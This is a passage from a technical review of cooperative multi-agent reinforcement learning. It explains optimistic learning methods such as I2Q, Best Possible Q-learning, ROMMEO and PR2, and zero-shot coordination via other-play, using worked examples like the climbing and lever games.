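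The method, called negative update intervals, tries to learn such a range for each choice. The agent records the highest total reward the choice has earned and at first sets the range's lower limit equal to it. It lowers the limit a little whenever an episode's reward comes close to the highest, which suggests that the team is coordinating. The agent learns only from episodes whose reward reaches the limit, so in effect it averages over chance variation in rewards while ignoring the low rewards caused by clashing actions.

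In 30 runs per setting, agents using these intervals mostly settled on the best equipment, even when they chose out of each other's sight. A few runs went wrong when all rewards were random. The method depends on the worst reward for good teamwork staying above the penalty for a clash. If bad luck can make the reward for good teamwork as low as that penalty, no lower limit separates the two. The agent also has to know which choice an episode represents. Here, the researchers told the program which equipment the agent had picked up.

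### I2Q and ideal transitions

In a game with several states, an agent that can't see its teammates' actions can still see which state the team reaches. In *I2Q*, Jiang and Lu use this to give independent learners a stable target. The agent's chance of reaching each next state depends on what its teammates do, so it shifts as they learn. Jiang and Lu replace these probabilities with "ideal transitions", the probabilities the agent would face if its teammates always gave the best reply to its action.

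They proved that ordinary Q-learning on the ideal transitions produces the optimistic value. The optimal joint value satisfies

Q(s, a) = E[r + γ max Q(s′, a′)],

where the maximum runs over all joint actions in the next state. Taking the maximum over the teammates' current actions on both sides gives an equation for max Q(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ). It is the same equation that agent i's own Q-values satisfy under ideal transitions. The equation has only one solution, so the two must be equal. If there is a single optimal joint policy, each agent then picks its own part of it.

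The agent still has to find out what its ideal transitions are. I2Q does this by learning the value of moving from one state to another, whatever actions caused the move:

V(s, s′) = r + γ max V(s′, s″),

where s″ ranges over the states that can follow s′. In a deterministic environment the best next state is worth exactly as much as the best joint action. Which moves are possible doesn't depend on how often the teammates make them, so old experience stays valid as they learn. For each of its own actions, the agent looks at the states that have followed it and assumes that the best of these will follow again. Suppose the climbing game led to a different state for each reward. After trying a, agent 1 would have seen the states worth 11, −30 and 0, and would plan on reaching the first.

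Jiang and Lu tested this on randomly generated games of three to six stages, with two agents and nine joint actions at each stage. They generated 100 games of each length and trained four times on each game. I2Q did better than plain independent learners, whose results varied widely and did not converge to the optimum. The rewards were drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, so these games seldom combine a good plan with penalties as disproportionate as those in the climbing game.

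To break ties between optimal joint plans, Jiang and Lu add a small random bonus to the reward for each move between states. All agents use the same bonuses, which stay fixed throughout training, so they will almost certainly agree on which tied plan is now best. If no bonus exceeds (1 − γ)ε, the bonuses add up to at most ε, and the team loses at most ε by following them. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, each bonus is at most 0.01.

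The bonuses have two weaknesses. They make tied plans differ only slightly in value, so a larger estimation error can still lead agents to choose different plans. They also depend only on the states a plan passes through, so two plans that pass through the same states stay tied. In the penalty game, for example, (a, a) and (c, c) would get the same bonus if they led to the same next state.

Random transitions are a further difficulty, since I2Q may count on a next state that only luck can deliver. Jiang and Lu give a bound on the resulting error in terms of p, the probability that the assumed state really follows when the teammates give their best reply. As a share of the full range of possible long-run values, the error is at most

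(1 − p)/(1 − γp).

At γ = 0.9, this is 9 per cent if p is 0.99 and 53 per cent if p is 0.9, so the guarantee is weak unless the environment is very nearly deterministic.

### Best Possible Q-learning

Best Possible Q-learning, by the same researchers, treats the two sources of a bad result differently: the agent averages over the environment's randomness and takes the maximum over its teammates' behaviour. Jiang, Su and Lu give the update as

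Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) ← max(Qᵢ(s, aᵢ), E[r + γ max Qᵢ(s′, a′ᵢ)]),

where the average assumes one particular way the teammates might behave, chosen at random for each update. The only change from distributed Q-learning is that the agent compares its estimate with an average instead of a single result. In a deterministic environment, the two rules coincide when the teammates' behaviour is deterministic too.

In the climbing game with the random reward, agent 1's action b gives an average reward of −30 when agent 2 plays a, 7 when it plays b and 0 when it plays c. The highest average is 7 for b and 11 for a, so agent 1 correctly prefers a. If agent 2 mixes its actions, the average for each of agent 1's actions lies between that action's lowest and highest averages, so the maximum doesn't change.

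If the estimates start low, they converge to the optimistic value. No update can lift them above it, because no teammate behaviour earns more than the best reply. They also never fall, and each update that uses the best reply moves them closer to the optimistic value. The guarantee requires the agent to sample all possible teammate behaviours. It also requires a single optimal joint policy, a condition Jiang and Lu state in the summary of the version they published in 2025. I2Q's random bonuses might help with ties here too, because they change the game's rewards and not the learning rule.

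Obtaining those averages is the hard part. An agent that can't see its teammates has to group its experience by how they were behaving, for instance by collecting a separate batch while everyone's policy stays fixed. Each batch must also be large. If agent 1 averages ten plays of (b, b), the average exceeds 11 in about 5 per cent of batches, and one such batch is enough to make b permanently look better than a. With 100 plays per batch, the chance of an average above 11 is below one in ten million.

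Separate batches require a lot of experience, so the version with neural networks keeps everything in one store, as ordinary independent learners do. According to Jiang, Su and Lu, the store still has the necessary variety because its samples come from different stages of the teammates' learning. This is plausible, but the proof doesn't cover this version. Jiang and Lu report that the method clearly outperformed earlier ones on various cooperative tasks.

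### Optimistic policy gradients

Optimism can worsen results when neural networks estimate the Q-values. In *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained hysteretic networks on the cooking game Overcooked and found that the most optimistic ones had the highest Q-values and the worst results. Each estimate is used to compute the estimates for earlier states, so errors spread when the agent is slow to correct them.

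Zhao and colleagues' alternative, first posted in 2023, leaves the value estimates alone and makes only the policy update optimistic. The update uses the advantage, which is how much better or worse an action turned out than the agents usually do from that state. An ordinary policy gradient makes an action more likely after a positive advantage and less likely after a negative one. They set every negative advantage to zero, which can take a single line of code. A softer version multiplies negative advantages by a number η between 0 and 1.

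In the climbing game, two agents that choose at random average −3.4. Relative to that, agent 1's action a has an average advantage of −2.9, so an ordinary update makes it less likely. Setting negative advantages to zero raises a's average advantage to 6.0, compared with 4.6 for b and 7.1 for c. Because a is now slightly above the mean of the three, agent 1 keeps choosing it about as often while its partner learns. Once the team averages 6, only (a, a) and (b, b) have positive advantages, 5 and 1 respectively.

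Zhao and colleagues added this change to MAPPO and ran the games from the 2020 benchmark. The new method scored the maximum of 275 in the climbing game and 250 in the penalty game at every k down to −100. Ordinary MAPPO again ended at 175 in the climbing game and, once k was −25 or lower, at 50 in the penalty game. Two methods that encourage general exploration, without optimism about teammates, got the same low scores. Zhao and colleagues also proved that the optimal policy is a fixed point of the new update, so agents that reach it will stay there. The proof doesn't show that agents will reach it, and agents that play (b, b) with certainty will also keep doing so.

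The method beat its rivals in 13 of the 19 test tasks, which included the small matrix games, and matched them in the other six. The rivals all date from 2022 or earlier. In eleven of the tasks, separate agents control the joints of a simulated robot, and in one of these, 17 agents have to make a humanoid stand up. Returns in one robot task improved steadily as η fell, which is good evidence that removing negative advantages caused the gain. It is less clear that the gain came from better coordination, because earlier researchers had found that a similar change helps single agents by keeping them from giving up exploration too soon.

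The method learns more slowly at first in the robot tasks because it discards the information in bad results. It also still handles random rewards poorly. If (b, b) gives a reward of either 14 or 0, each 14 makes b more likely, but a 0 never makes it less likely. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adjusting η, but they leave tests with random rewards to future work.

### Optimism as risk-seeking

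Most of these methods are rules of thumb for how much bad news to ignore. Zhang and colleagues derived a rule of this kind in 2025 from the theory of convex risk measures, which comes from finance. Such a measure assigns a risk to an uncertain payoff and meets three conditions:

- A payoff that is at least as good in every case is no riskier.
- Adding a sure amount m lowers the risk by m.
- A blend of two payoffs is no riskier than the same blend of their risks.

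A standard theorem shows that every such measure amounts to imagining an unfavourable set of probabilities, with a penalty for departing from the real ones. Zhang and colleagues reverse the sign, so that the agent imagines a favourable set. If π is the team's real policy and π̂ the imagined one, the value of a state is

V(s) = max over π̂ of (average of Q(s, a) under π̂ − D(π̂, π)),

where D measures how far π̂ departs from π. The agent can suppose that the team will do better than it does now, but it pays for each departure from the team's actual behaviour. With a common choice of D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence divided by a number β, the best π̂ gives

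V(s) = (1/β) log E[exp(βQ(s, a))],

with the average now taken under the real policy π. As β goes to zero this becomes the ordinary average, and as β grows it approaches the maximum over the actions the team still tries. Applying the same formula to each of agent 1's actions in the climbing game, with a random partner, gives these values.

| β | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | -6.3 | -7.7 | 3.7 |
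| 0.1 | 3.0 | 0.2 | 4.0 |
| 0.2 | 6.0 | 2.6 | 4.3 |
| 1 | 9.9 | 5.9 | 5.2 |
| Very large | 11 | 7 | 6 |

Action a becomes the highest-valued action at a β of about 1/8. Unlike the plain maximum, this value still depends on what the partner does. At β = 1, an agent at (b, b) should switch to a once its partner plays a in more than 1.8 per cent of rounds, compared with about 77 per cent for an agent that averages its rewards. But if the partner never plays a, a is worth −30 at any β. Zhang and colleagues prove that, among deterministic policies, their update stops at exactly the Nash equilibria. Agents that have stopped exploring at an inferior equilibrium therefore stay there, however optimistic they are.

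In the ball-balancing task, optimism raised the average score only slightly. Hysteretic learning scored 167.9, between the plain learners and the best optimistic version. The clearer benefit was more consistent scores across runs, with a standard deviation of 1.6 for the best optimistic version and 2.0 for hysteretic learning, compared with 4.1 for the plain learners.

In its exact form, this approach separates the effects of the environment's randomness from those of the agents' choices, as Best Possible Q-learning does. Q(s, a) averages over the randomness, and the optimism applies only to the choice of actions. An agent that learns from samples can't separate the two, because it applies the exponential to each reward as it arrives. Suppose the agents have settled on (b, b), which pays 14 or 0. At β = 1, such an agent would value it at 13.3, above the 11 from (a, a). Zhang and colleagues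 therefore assume deterministic transitions when they derive the version for independent learners.

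## An objective conditioned on teammates' optimality

The methods described so far make an agent optimistic by using a maximum or a rule for how much to ignore poor results. An agent can also estimate the probability that its own play is optimal, given that its teammates play optimally. It can then include evidence about what its teammates actually do in the calculation, like any other evidence. This approach extends control as inference, a method for single agents.

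### Control as inference for one agent

Reinforcement learning normally looks for the actions that earn the most. Control as inference asks instead what an agent probably did, given that it behaved optimally. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, sets out the standard version. Each time step has a binary variable O, which equals 1 if the behaviour at that step is optimal. Its probability depends on the reward:

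P(O = 1 | s, a) = exp(r(s, a)).

A probability cannot exceed 1, so the rewards have to be zero or negative. If rewards have an upper limit, the designer can subtract that limit from all of them without changing which actions are best.

Suppose a lone agent chooses between actions worth 11, 7 and 5. Subtracting 11 leaves 0, −4 and −6, so the three actions are optimal with probabilities of 1, 0.018 and 0.002. If the agent was equally likely to choose each action beforehand, Bayes' rule gives the actions probabilities of 98, 1.8 and 0.2 per cent given O = 1. Many versions also divide the reward by a temperature α. At α = 4 the probabilities are 63, 23 and 14 per cent, and as α approaches zero the probability of the best action approaches 1.

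In longer tasks, the exact distribution is usually too hard to compute, so the agent fits a policy π that comes as close to it as possible. Levine shows that this amounts to maximising

E[Σ (r(s, a) + αH(π(·|s)))],

where the sum runs over time steps. H is the policy's entropy, which is zero for a deterministic policy and highest for one that chooses all actions equally often. This objective is called maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, and *FLAG* (2026) still starts from it for single agents.

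Conditioning on optimal behaviour can make an agent take reckless risks. Suppose an action leads to a state worth 10 or a state worth −100, with equal probability. Conditioned on optimality, the good state is almost certain, and the action is valued at log(½e¹⁰ + ½e⁻¹⁰⁰), or about 9.3, although it averages −45. Levine explains that the agent is in effect assuming it can influence the environment's dynamics, with a penalty for departing from the true ones. Holding the dynamics at their true probabilities and letting only the policy vary fixes this. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) takes the same approach and notes that letting the dynamics vary shifts them towards high-value states.

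### Optimality when the reward depends on others

In a team, the formula for O no longer works, because the reward also depends on teammates' actions. In the climbing game, action a is agent 1's part of the optimum, but it can earn 11, −30 or 0, depending on what agent 2 does. Using a's average reward against a random partner would lead to relative overgeneralization.

Tian, Wen and colleagues (2019), in *A Regularized Opponent Model with Maximum Entropy Objective*, therefore gave each agent its own variable with a weaker meaning. For agent i, oᵢ = 1 means that the agent is playing its part of an optimum, whether or not the team gets the highest reward. The reward is evidence about this only if the teammates are playing their parts too:

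P(oᵢ = 1 | o₋ᵢ = 1, s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) ∝ exp(R(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)).

The condition o₋ᵢ = 1 means that all of agent i's teammates are playing optimally. Without this condition, a reward of −30 could be either agent's fault. If agent 2 is known to be playing optimally, the −30 is evidence against agent 1's action.

Agent i's objective is to maximise

log P(oᵢ = 1 at every step | o₋ᵢ = 1 at every step).

The method is called ROMMEO, after the paper's title. "Opponent" here means any other agent, including a teammate.

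### The lower bound

Agent i doesn't know what optimal teammates would do, so it has to add up the possibilities. In a one-shot game, the objective is, apart from a constant,

log Σ P(a₋ᵢ) exp(R(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)),

where the sum runs over all joint actions and P(a₋ᵢ) is the prior probability of the teammates' actions. Tian and colleagues treat agent i's own actions as equally likely beforehand.

They then introduce two distributions for the agent to learn. The teammate model ρ(a₋ᵢ) gives the probability of each combination of teammates' actions. The conditional policy π(aᵢ|a₋ᵢ) gives agent i's reply to each combination. Multiplying and dividing every term of the sum by ρ(a₋ᵢ)π(aᵢ|a₋ᵢ) turns the objective into the logarithm of an average:

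log E[P(a₋ᵢ) exp(R(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)) / (ρ(a₋ᵢ) π(aᵢ|a₋ᵢ))],

with actions now drawn from ρ and π. The logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms, a fact known as Jensen's inequality. The objective is therefore at least

E[R(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)] + E[H(π(·|a₋ᵢ))] − KL(ρ‖P).

The agent maximises this lower bound. Over several steps, the bound is the sum of the same expression at each step, because the environment's true dynamics appear in both distributions and cancel.

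The expected reward depends on the actions the model predicts for teammates, not the actions they actually take. Maximising it changes the teammate model as well as the policy, because predicting better actions raises the expected reward. An ordinary teammate model is fitted only to past actions, so the reward has no effect on it.

The entropy term favours replies that spread probability over several actions. It applies only to agent i's reply to a given teammate action, so it does not reward uncertainty about the teammates.

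The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence Σ ρ(a₋ᵢ) log(ρ(a₋ᵢ)/P(a₋ᵢ)), is a penalty that is zero when the model ρ matches P and grows as the two diverge. It is infinite if ρ gives positive probability to an action that has zero probability under P.

The penalty's effect depends on where P comes from. Strictly, P should describe how optimal teammates behave, because the calculation assumes that they are optimal. But an agent that knew this would have little left to learn. Tian and colleagues instead use the frequencies of the teammates' past actions. This choice doesn't follow from the derivation, but there is a practical argument for it. Real teammates can't see agent i's conditional policy, so they may not learn the behaviour that agent i's model expects of them, and a good reply to that expected behaviour can then bring very little reward.

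ROMMEO thus treats teammates as Levine's uncorrected method treats chance. Both let the agent assume a favourable outcome, with a penalty that grows the more unlikely that outcome has been. This is a mistake with chance, which has no tendency to favour the agent, but it may be reasonable with a teammate that shares its reward.

### The policy and the teammate model

The bound can be maximised in two steps. For a given teammate action, the best conditional policy is

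π(aᵢ|s, a₋ᵢ) = exp(Q(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)/α) / Σ exp(Q(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)/α),

where the sum runs over agent i's actions and the temperature α is now the weight on entropy. With this policy, the teammate action has a value of

W(s, a₋ᵢ) = α log Σ exp(Q(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)/α),

which is close to the highest Q-value available in reply when α is small. The best teammate model is then

ρ(a₋ᵢ|s) ∝ P(a₋ᵢ|s) exp(W(s, a₋ᵢ)).

The model gives more weight to an action the more often the teammates have played it, and that weight grows exponentially with how good a reply agent i has to the action.

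To learn Q in games with several states, the agent repeatedly moves Q(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) towards r + γE[V(s′)], where V(s) = log Σ P(a₋ᵢ|s) exp(W(s, a₋ᵢ)). The agent averages over the next state, so it is optimistic about its teammates' actions but not about random outcomes. If (b, b) gives a reward of 14 or 0 with equal probability, the Q-value of (b, b) settles at 7. To make this update, the agent must see its teammates' actions after each round.

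The agent still can't see its teammates' upcoming actions when it chooses its own, so it samples an imagined teammate action from ρ and then samples its reply to that action from π.

### The climbing game at temperature 1

In the climbing game, agent 1 weights each of agent 2's actions by its past frequency times a sum of exponentials over that action's column of the reward table. At α = 1, the sum is e¹¹ + e⁻³⁰ + e⁰, or about 59,875, for a, about 1,500 for b, and about 150 for c. Agent 1's model then depends on agent 2's record as follows.

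| Agent 2's past frequencies of a, b and c | Model's probability of a | of b | of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 97% | 2% | Below 1% |
| 0.01, 0.01, 0.98 | 79% | 2% | 19% |
| 0.001, 0.001, 0.998 | 28% | 1% | 71% |

Agent 1 nearly always replies to an imagined a with a, so it plays a about as often as its model expects a.

With uniform past play, the expected reward in the bound is 10.881, the entropy adds 0.015 and the penalty subtracts 0.967, for a total of 9.929. A model that copied past play would have no penalty, but its total would be only 7.776.

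Agent 1's model ranks a above c as long as agent 2 has played a at least once for every 398 times it played c. If agent 2 has settled on b, it needs to have played a about once for every 40 times it played b. An agent that averages its rewards would prefer a only if it expected agent 2 to play a about 77 per cent of the time or more. But if agent 2 has never played a, the model assigns no probability to a, however high the reward.

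Agent 2 is more cautious than agent 1 because it can earn 6 by replying to c with b, which is more than agent 1 can earn against c. If agent 1 has played c 98 per cent of the time and split the rest evenly between the other two actions, agent 2's model assigns a probability of 52 per cent to action a. If agent 1 has played c 99.8 per cent of the time, that probability is only 10 per cent. Tian and colleagues print the table transposed, so their first agent corresponds to agent 2 here.

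Optimism lowers an agent's reward while its partner's policy stays the same. If agent 2 keeps playing c 98 per cent of the time, agent 1 earns about 0.8 per round with the policy from the second row of the table, compared with 5 from always playing c. The loss is worthwhile only if agent 2 eventually moves to a.

At temperature 1, the agents are optimistic in the same way as Zhang and colleagues' risk-seeking agents. Combining ρ and π shows that agent i plays each action with probability proportional to the average of exp(R) over its teammates' past play. The logarithm of that average is Zhang and colleagues' risk-seeking value at β = 1.

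The degree of optimism therefore depends on the units of reward. Dividing every reward in the climbing game by ten leaves the optimum and the equilibria unchanged, but with uniform past play, action a then has a probability of only 35 per cent in agent 1's model. Lowering the temperature α raises this only to 45 per cent, even as α approaches zero, because α weights the entropy and not the penalty. To restore the original behaviour, the designer would have to scale the rewards back up or reduce the weight on the penalty.

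### Ties remain

In the penalty game, the rewards give the model no basis for favoring a or c. The two columns contain the same rewards in a different order, so W is the same for both at every temperature, and the ratio of ρ(a) to ρ(c) equals their ratio in past play. If each agent has played a and c equally often, each agent's model gives them equal probability, and the agents match only half the time. Their average reward is then about −45 when k = −100.

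A small lead for one plan doesn't solve the problem either. If both agents have played a 60 per cent of the time and c 40 per cent, each imagines its teammate playing a in 60 per cent of rounds and plays a that often itself. They match in 52 per cent of rounds and average about −43. On average the lead doesn't grow, because ROMMEO draws the imagined action at random. An agent that always replied to the model's *most likely* action would play a every time.

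### The matrix and continuous experiments

Tian and colleagues tested ROMMEO-Q, a version that stores Q-values in a table, on the climbing game for 100 episodes. The baselines included Claus and Boutilier's joint-action learners, frequency maximum Q-learning and probabilistic recursive reasoning (PR2), a related method described below. ROMMEO-Q converged to the optimum significantly more often than these baselines. The average rewards differ less than the convergence rates, because the reward for settling on (b, b) is only 4 below the optimum.

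Early in training, mismatches between a and b brought heavy penalties, and both the agents' policies and their models of their partners moved sharply away from a. Later, each model predicted that the partner would play a before the partner had fully learned to do so. The agent played a in response, which gave the partner a better record to learn from. This fits the calculation above, where a little past play of a is enough to support a confident model.

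The comparison also included an ablation that tested the value of the learned model ρ by replacing it with the frequencies of past actions. With uniform past play and α = 1, the ablated agent would play a in 34 per cent of rounds and c in 42 per cent, while an agent using the full method would play a in 97 per cent. Once its partner had settled on c, the ablated agent would almost always reply with c. Both versions use the same conditional policy, so the full method plays the optimal action more often because it lets reward influence the teammate model.

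For continuous actions, Tian and colleagues used a neural-network version called ROMMEO-AC. They tested it on the max of two quadratics, in the form Wei and colleagues had used. The agents started midway between the two peaks, where small improvements lead to the inferior one. ROMMEO-AC reached the better peak within 200 episodes of 25 steps. PR2 also reached it but needed many more steps, and most of the other methods ended at the inferior peak. The teammate models again moved towards the optimum ahead of the policies.

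ROMMEO-AC needed no separate exploration phase and no schedule for lowering the temperature. But each of the two games has only two agents, one state and one optimum, so the experiments don't test the method on larger teams, delayed rewards or ties between optima. The experiments also date from 2019, and the rival algorithms are from that year or earlier.

### What the theorems guarantee

Tian and colleagues proved that alternately updating the policy and the teammate model never lowers the Q-values, and that the tabular version converges in symmetric games with a single global optimum.

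The climbing game isn't symmetric, because (c, b) earns 6 but (b, c) earns 0. The penalty game is symmetric but has two optima. The max of two quadratics meets both conditions, but the theorem doesn't cover the neural networks that learned it. So the success in the main experiments is evidence about how the method behaves in practice, but it doesn't illustrate the theorem.

The central step of the proof shows that each update shrinks the distance between any two tables of Q-values to at most γ times what it was, so repeated updates converge to a single table. This step doesn't assume symmetry or a single optimum, but it requires P to stay fixed. In actual learning, P changes whenever the teammates change, and so does the table the agent is converging to.

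Even with a fixed P, the agent converges to the solution of its objective, which need not be the game's optimum. In the last row of the table above, agent 1 plays c about 70 per cent of the time because that is the solution of its objective. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that reaching the optimum also depends on how the teammates learn. All their evidence comes from self-play, where every agent uses the same method, and they left other partners to future work.

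### Probabilistic recursive reasoning

ROMMEO builds on an earlier method by two of the same researchers. Wen, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Probabilistic Recursive Reasoning for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, reversed the order of the two choices. A PR2 agent first considers its own action and then predicts how the others would respond to it:

ρ(a₋ᵢ|s, aᵢ) ∝ exp(Q(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)).

This is a soft version of the optimistic assumption. The value of an action becomes log Σ exp(Q(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)), where the sum is over the teammates' actions. In the climbing game, agent 1 values a at 11.0, b at 7.0 and c at 6.3, which are almost the same as each action's maximum over agent 2's actions.

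Past play doesn't appear in this formula. A PR2 agent's model comes entirely from its own Q-values, so it still predicts that a partner that has always played c is likely to answer a with a. The model also assumes the partner can respond to the agent's action, which is impossible when they choose simultaneously. The prediction comes true only if the partner independently arrives at the same plan. ROMMEO's model avoids both problems because it predicts the partner's action without conditioning on the agent's own and is penalized for departing from the partner's past play.

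The convergence theorem for PR2 covers symmetric games with just one equilibrium. This excludes Hi-Lo and every other game in which the agents could settle on an inferior equilibrium.

In the max of two quadratics, PR2 agents trained together reached the better peak, while the other methods usually ended at the worse one. Wen and colleagues also paired a PR2 agent with partners that used four other learning methods. With a partner that used MADDPG or an ordinary teammate model, the pair reached only the worse peak. With an independent learner or a multi-agent soft Q-learner, the pair settled on neither peak. A PR2 agent's optimism therefore led to the better outcome only when its partner also used PR2. ROMMEO's penalty might reduce this dependence on the partner, but Tian and colleagues didn't test that.

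### Multi-agent soft Q-learning

Multi-agent soft Q-learning, which Wei and colleagues used to reach the better peak in 72 per cent of runs, applies control as inference to the team as a whole. Each agent learns to draw joint actions with probability proportional to exp(Q/α), as though a single controller were choosing for everyone. In the climbing game, this gives (a, a) a probability of 26 per cent at α = 10 and 97 per cent at α = 1.

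The second figure matches the first row of the ROMMEO table because, at α = 1 and with uniform past play, ROMMEO's model and conditional policy together produce the same distribution over joint actions as the soft Q-learner. The methods differ once the teammates' past play is no longer uniform, because the soft Q-learner does not use it. It relies instead on the temperature, which Wei and colleagues held at 1 for the first 100 of 150 training epochs and then lowered to 0.001 over the next 15.

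The same method did much worse in later tests on this game. Wen and colleagues found that it had only a small chance of reaching the better peak, and both they and Tian and colleagues describe it as extremely sensitive to how the temperature falls. Some of the advantage of PR2 and ROMMEO over it may therefore come from a temperature schedule that suited the original experiment better than the later ones. According to *CURO* (2022), the method had been evaluated only in simple single-state games.

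### Later versions

Some later work kept the probabilistic framework but assumed less of the teammates. In *Modelling Bounded Rationality in Multi-Agent Interactions by Generalized Recursive Reasoning*, Wen, Yang and Wang (2019) start from ROMMEO's objective and observe that the PR2 formula makes an agent believe its partner will act in the agent's interest. They extend PR2 to deeper levels of reasoning, as in level-k theory. An agent can respond to partners one level below its own or to a mixture of all lower levels, so it can allow for partners that play badly.

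*Maximum Entropy Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) returns to a single optimality variable for the whole joint action. Its algorithm, HASAC, gives every agent an entropy bonus and updates the agents one after another. It converges to a quantal response equilibrium, in which each agent plays an action with probability proportional to exp(average Q/α), averaged over its teammates' actual behavior. The agents therefore escape bad equilibria by exploring more rather than by assuming better play from their teammates. In the climbing game, a HASAC agent paired with a random partner would still rank c first.

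The outcome depends heavily on temperature. Liu and colleagues used a game with three equilibria worth 5, 10 and 20, and started both agents with a 60 per cent preference for the worst one. The algorithms MAPPO and HAPPO, which have no comparable bonus, settled on the equilibrium worth 5. HASAC's results varied with temperature as follows.

| Temperature α | Where HASAC ended |
|---|---|
| 1 | Always at the equilibrium worth 5 |
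| 5 | Always at the equilibrium worth 20 |
| 10 | At the equilibrium worth 20 in 91% of rounds |
| 15 | At the equilibrium worth 20 in 56% of rounds |

The convergence theorem holds at all four temperatures, so a designer can't use it to choose between them. On larger tasks, HASAC was the best of the methods compared in 31 of 35 cases and won at least 90 per cent of battles on seven of eight StarCraft maps. These results are stronger evidence of practical value than the two small games, but they support entropy and careful updates rather than conditioning on teammates' optimality.

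Communication could break the ties that ROMMEO leaves unresolved. *Control as Probabilistic Inference as an Emergent Communication Mechanism* (2023) gives each of two agents an optimality variable and adds a message that both share. A shared message can point both agents to the same plan, which separate draws from two teammate models can't do.

ROMMEO seems to have had few direct successors. *Structured Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (October 2025) still said that work treating reinforcement learning as inference was largely concerned with single agents. It models a team as a network of probabilities with one binary variable per agent, intended as a basis for others' inference methods. *Think How Your Teammates Think* (2025) uses probabilistic inference to estimate what each teammate has observed, believes and will do, then filters these estimates by accuracy and relevance.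 Its models are meant to match teammates as they are, whereas ROMMEO deliberately shifts its model towards what they ought to do.

Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems*, combine PR2 with independent learners in games where each agent has its own goal. They caution that the predicted responses come from the agent's own critic and need not match what the others do. After training, they search for any agent that could do better by changing its strategy alone. This check would catch a PR2 agent whose partner doesn't respond as predicted, but not two agents stuck at (b, b) in the climbing game.

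## Partners trained separately and human partners

Most of the agents described so far played with the partners they had trained with, an arrangement called self-play. A team can reach the optimum in self-play and still fail when one member works with a new partner. If a task has several equally good joint plans, each training run settles on one of them more or less by chance. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, give the example of robots that avoid each other by swerving left or right. Robots from the same run always swerve compatibly, but robots from separate runs crash half the time.

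Zero-shot coordination means working well with an unfamiliar partner from the first encounter. In the usual version of the problem, designers may agree on a learning method beforehand, but each trains its own agents, and agents from different designers do not practice together.

### The lever game

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) introduced both the problem and its standard example. Two strangers each pull one of ten levers. For nine of the levers, the reward is 1 if both agents pull the same one. The reward is 0.9 if both pull the tenth, and nothing if they pull different levers. The nine levers have no labels that both agents know, so two agents who choose among them match one time in nine and average 0.11. If both pull the tenth lever, they get 0.9 every time.

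Two agents that train together have no reason to use the odd lever. They settle on one of the other nine and earn 1 in every round. Self-play agents did this in 30 training runs, then failed to coordinate with agents from other runs. An agent that assumes optimal teammates also avoids the odd lever, because it values that lever at 0.9 and each of the other nine at 1. As in the penalty game, the difficulty is a tie between optima, but here each pair has already broken the tie in training, and a new partner can't know how. People can also miss the safe option, as most of Faillo and colleagues' subjects did with the circles worth 10, 10 and 9.

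Researchers detect such failures by measuring cross-play, the reward that agents from separate training runs earn together. If one run produced the joint policy π = (π₁, π₂) and another produced π̂ = (π̂₁, π̂₂), their cross-play score is

XP(π, π̂) = ½ × (J(π₁, π̂₂) + J(π̂₁, π₂)).

In the lever game, self-play agents score 1 with their own partners and 0.11 on average in cross-play. Garrido-Merchán recommends using cross-play to check any team whose members act separately, because a team can earn a good average reward in self-play by relying on a convention that no outsider shares. A table of cross-play scores for many runs also shows which agents are compatible. *ConventionPlay* (2026) uses such a table to identify conventions, which it treats as sets of policies that earn high rewards together and low rewards with policies from incompatible sets.

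### Other-play

Hu and colleagues' remedy, other-play, trains an agent with a partner whose labels the training program has shuffled. A permissible shuffle φ is a symmetry of the game: it relabels the states, observations and actions without changing the rewards or any of the probabilities. In the lever game, every reordering of the nine equal levers is a symmetry, but swapping one of them with the odd lever is not. Other-play chooses the joint policy that maximises

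E[J(π₁, φ(π₂))],

where each symmetry φ is equally likely.

Suppose both agents have learned to pull lever 3. The shuffle moves the partner's choice to each of the nine levers equally often, so their average reward is 1/9. If both have learned to pull the odd lever, which the shuffle leaves in place, their average reward is 0.9. Relabelling both agents in the same way never changes their reward, so shuffling one agent's labels has the same effect as shuffling each agent's labels independently. The objective therefore equals the average reward of two agents whose designers could not agree on labels.

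In practice, the training program shuffles each agent's view of the game separately in every episode, and the agents can learn with any algorithm. The shuffled lever game still has an inferior equilibrium, in which both agents choose among the nine levers. An agent does better with the odd lever only if its partner pulls it more than 11 per cent of the time. In Hu and colleagues' 30 runs, however, other-play agents found the odd lever and earned 0.9 in both self-play and cross-play.

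They also tested other-play on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own. Players give each other a limited number of hints about colour or rank and try to play the cards in order, for a maximum score of 25. Swapping the colours leaves the rules unchanged, so the symmetries are the reorderings of the five colours. The researchers started from a self-play method called SAD. They extended it with other-play, with a side task in which the agent predicts whether its cards are playable, or with both, and trained 12 agents each way.

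| Training method | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores are almost identical, so they don't reveal the differences in cross-play. One SAD agent used a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", while a partner from another run took the same hint to mean "play your second card". Other-play prevents agents from giving particular colours a private meaning, but it can't remove every convention. One agent trained with other-play used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", and shuffling the colours doesn't remove this convention because it treats them all alike.

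### Ties that other-play leaves

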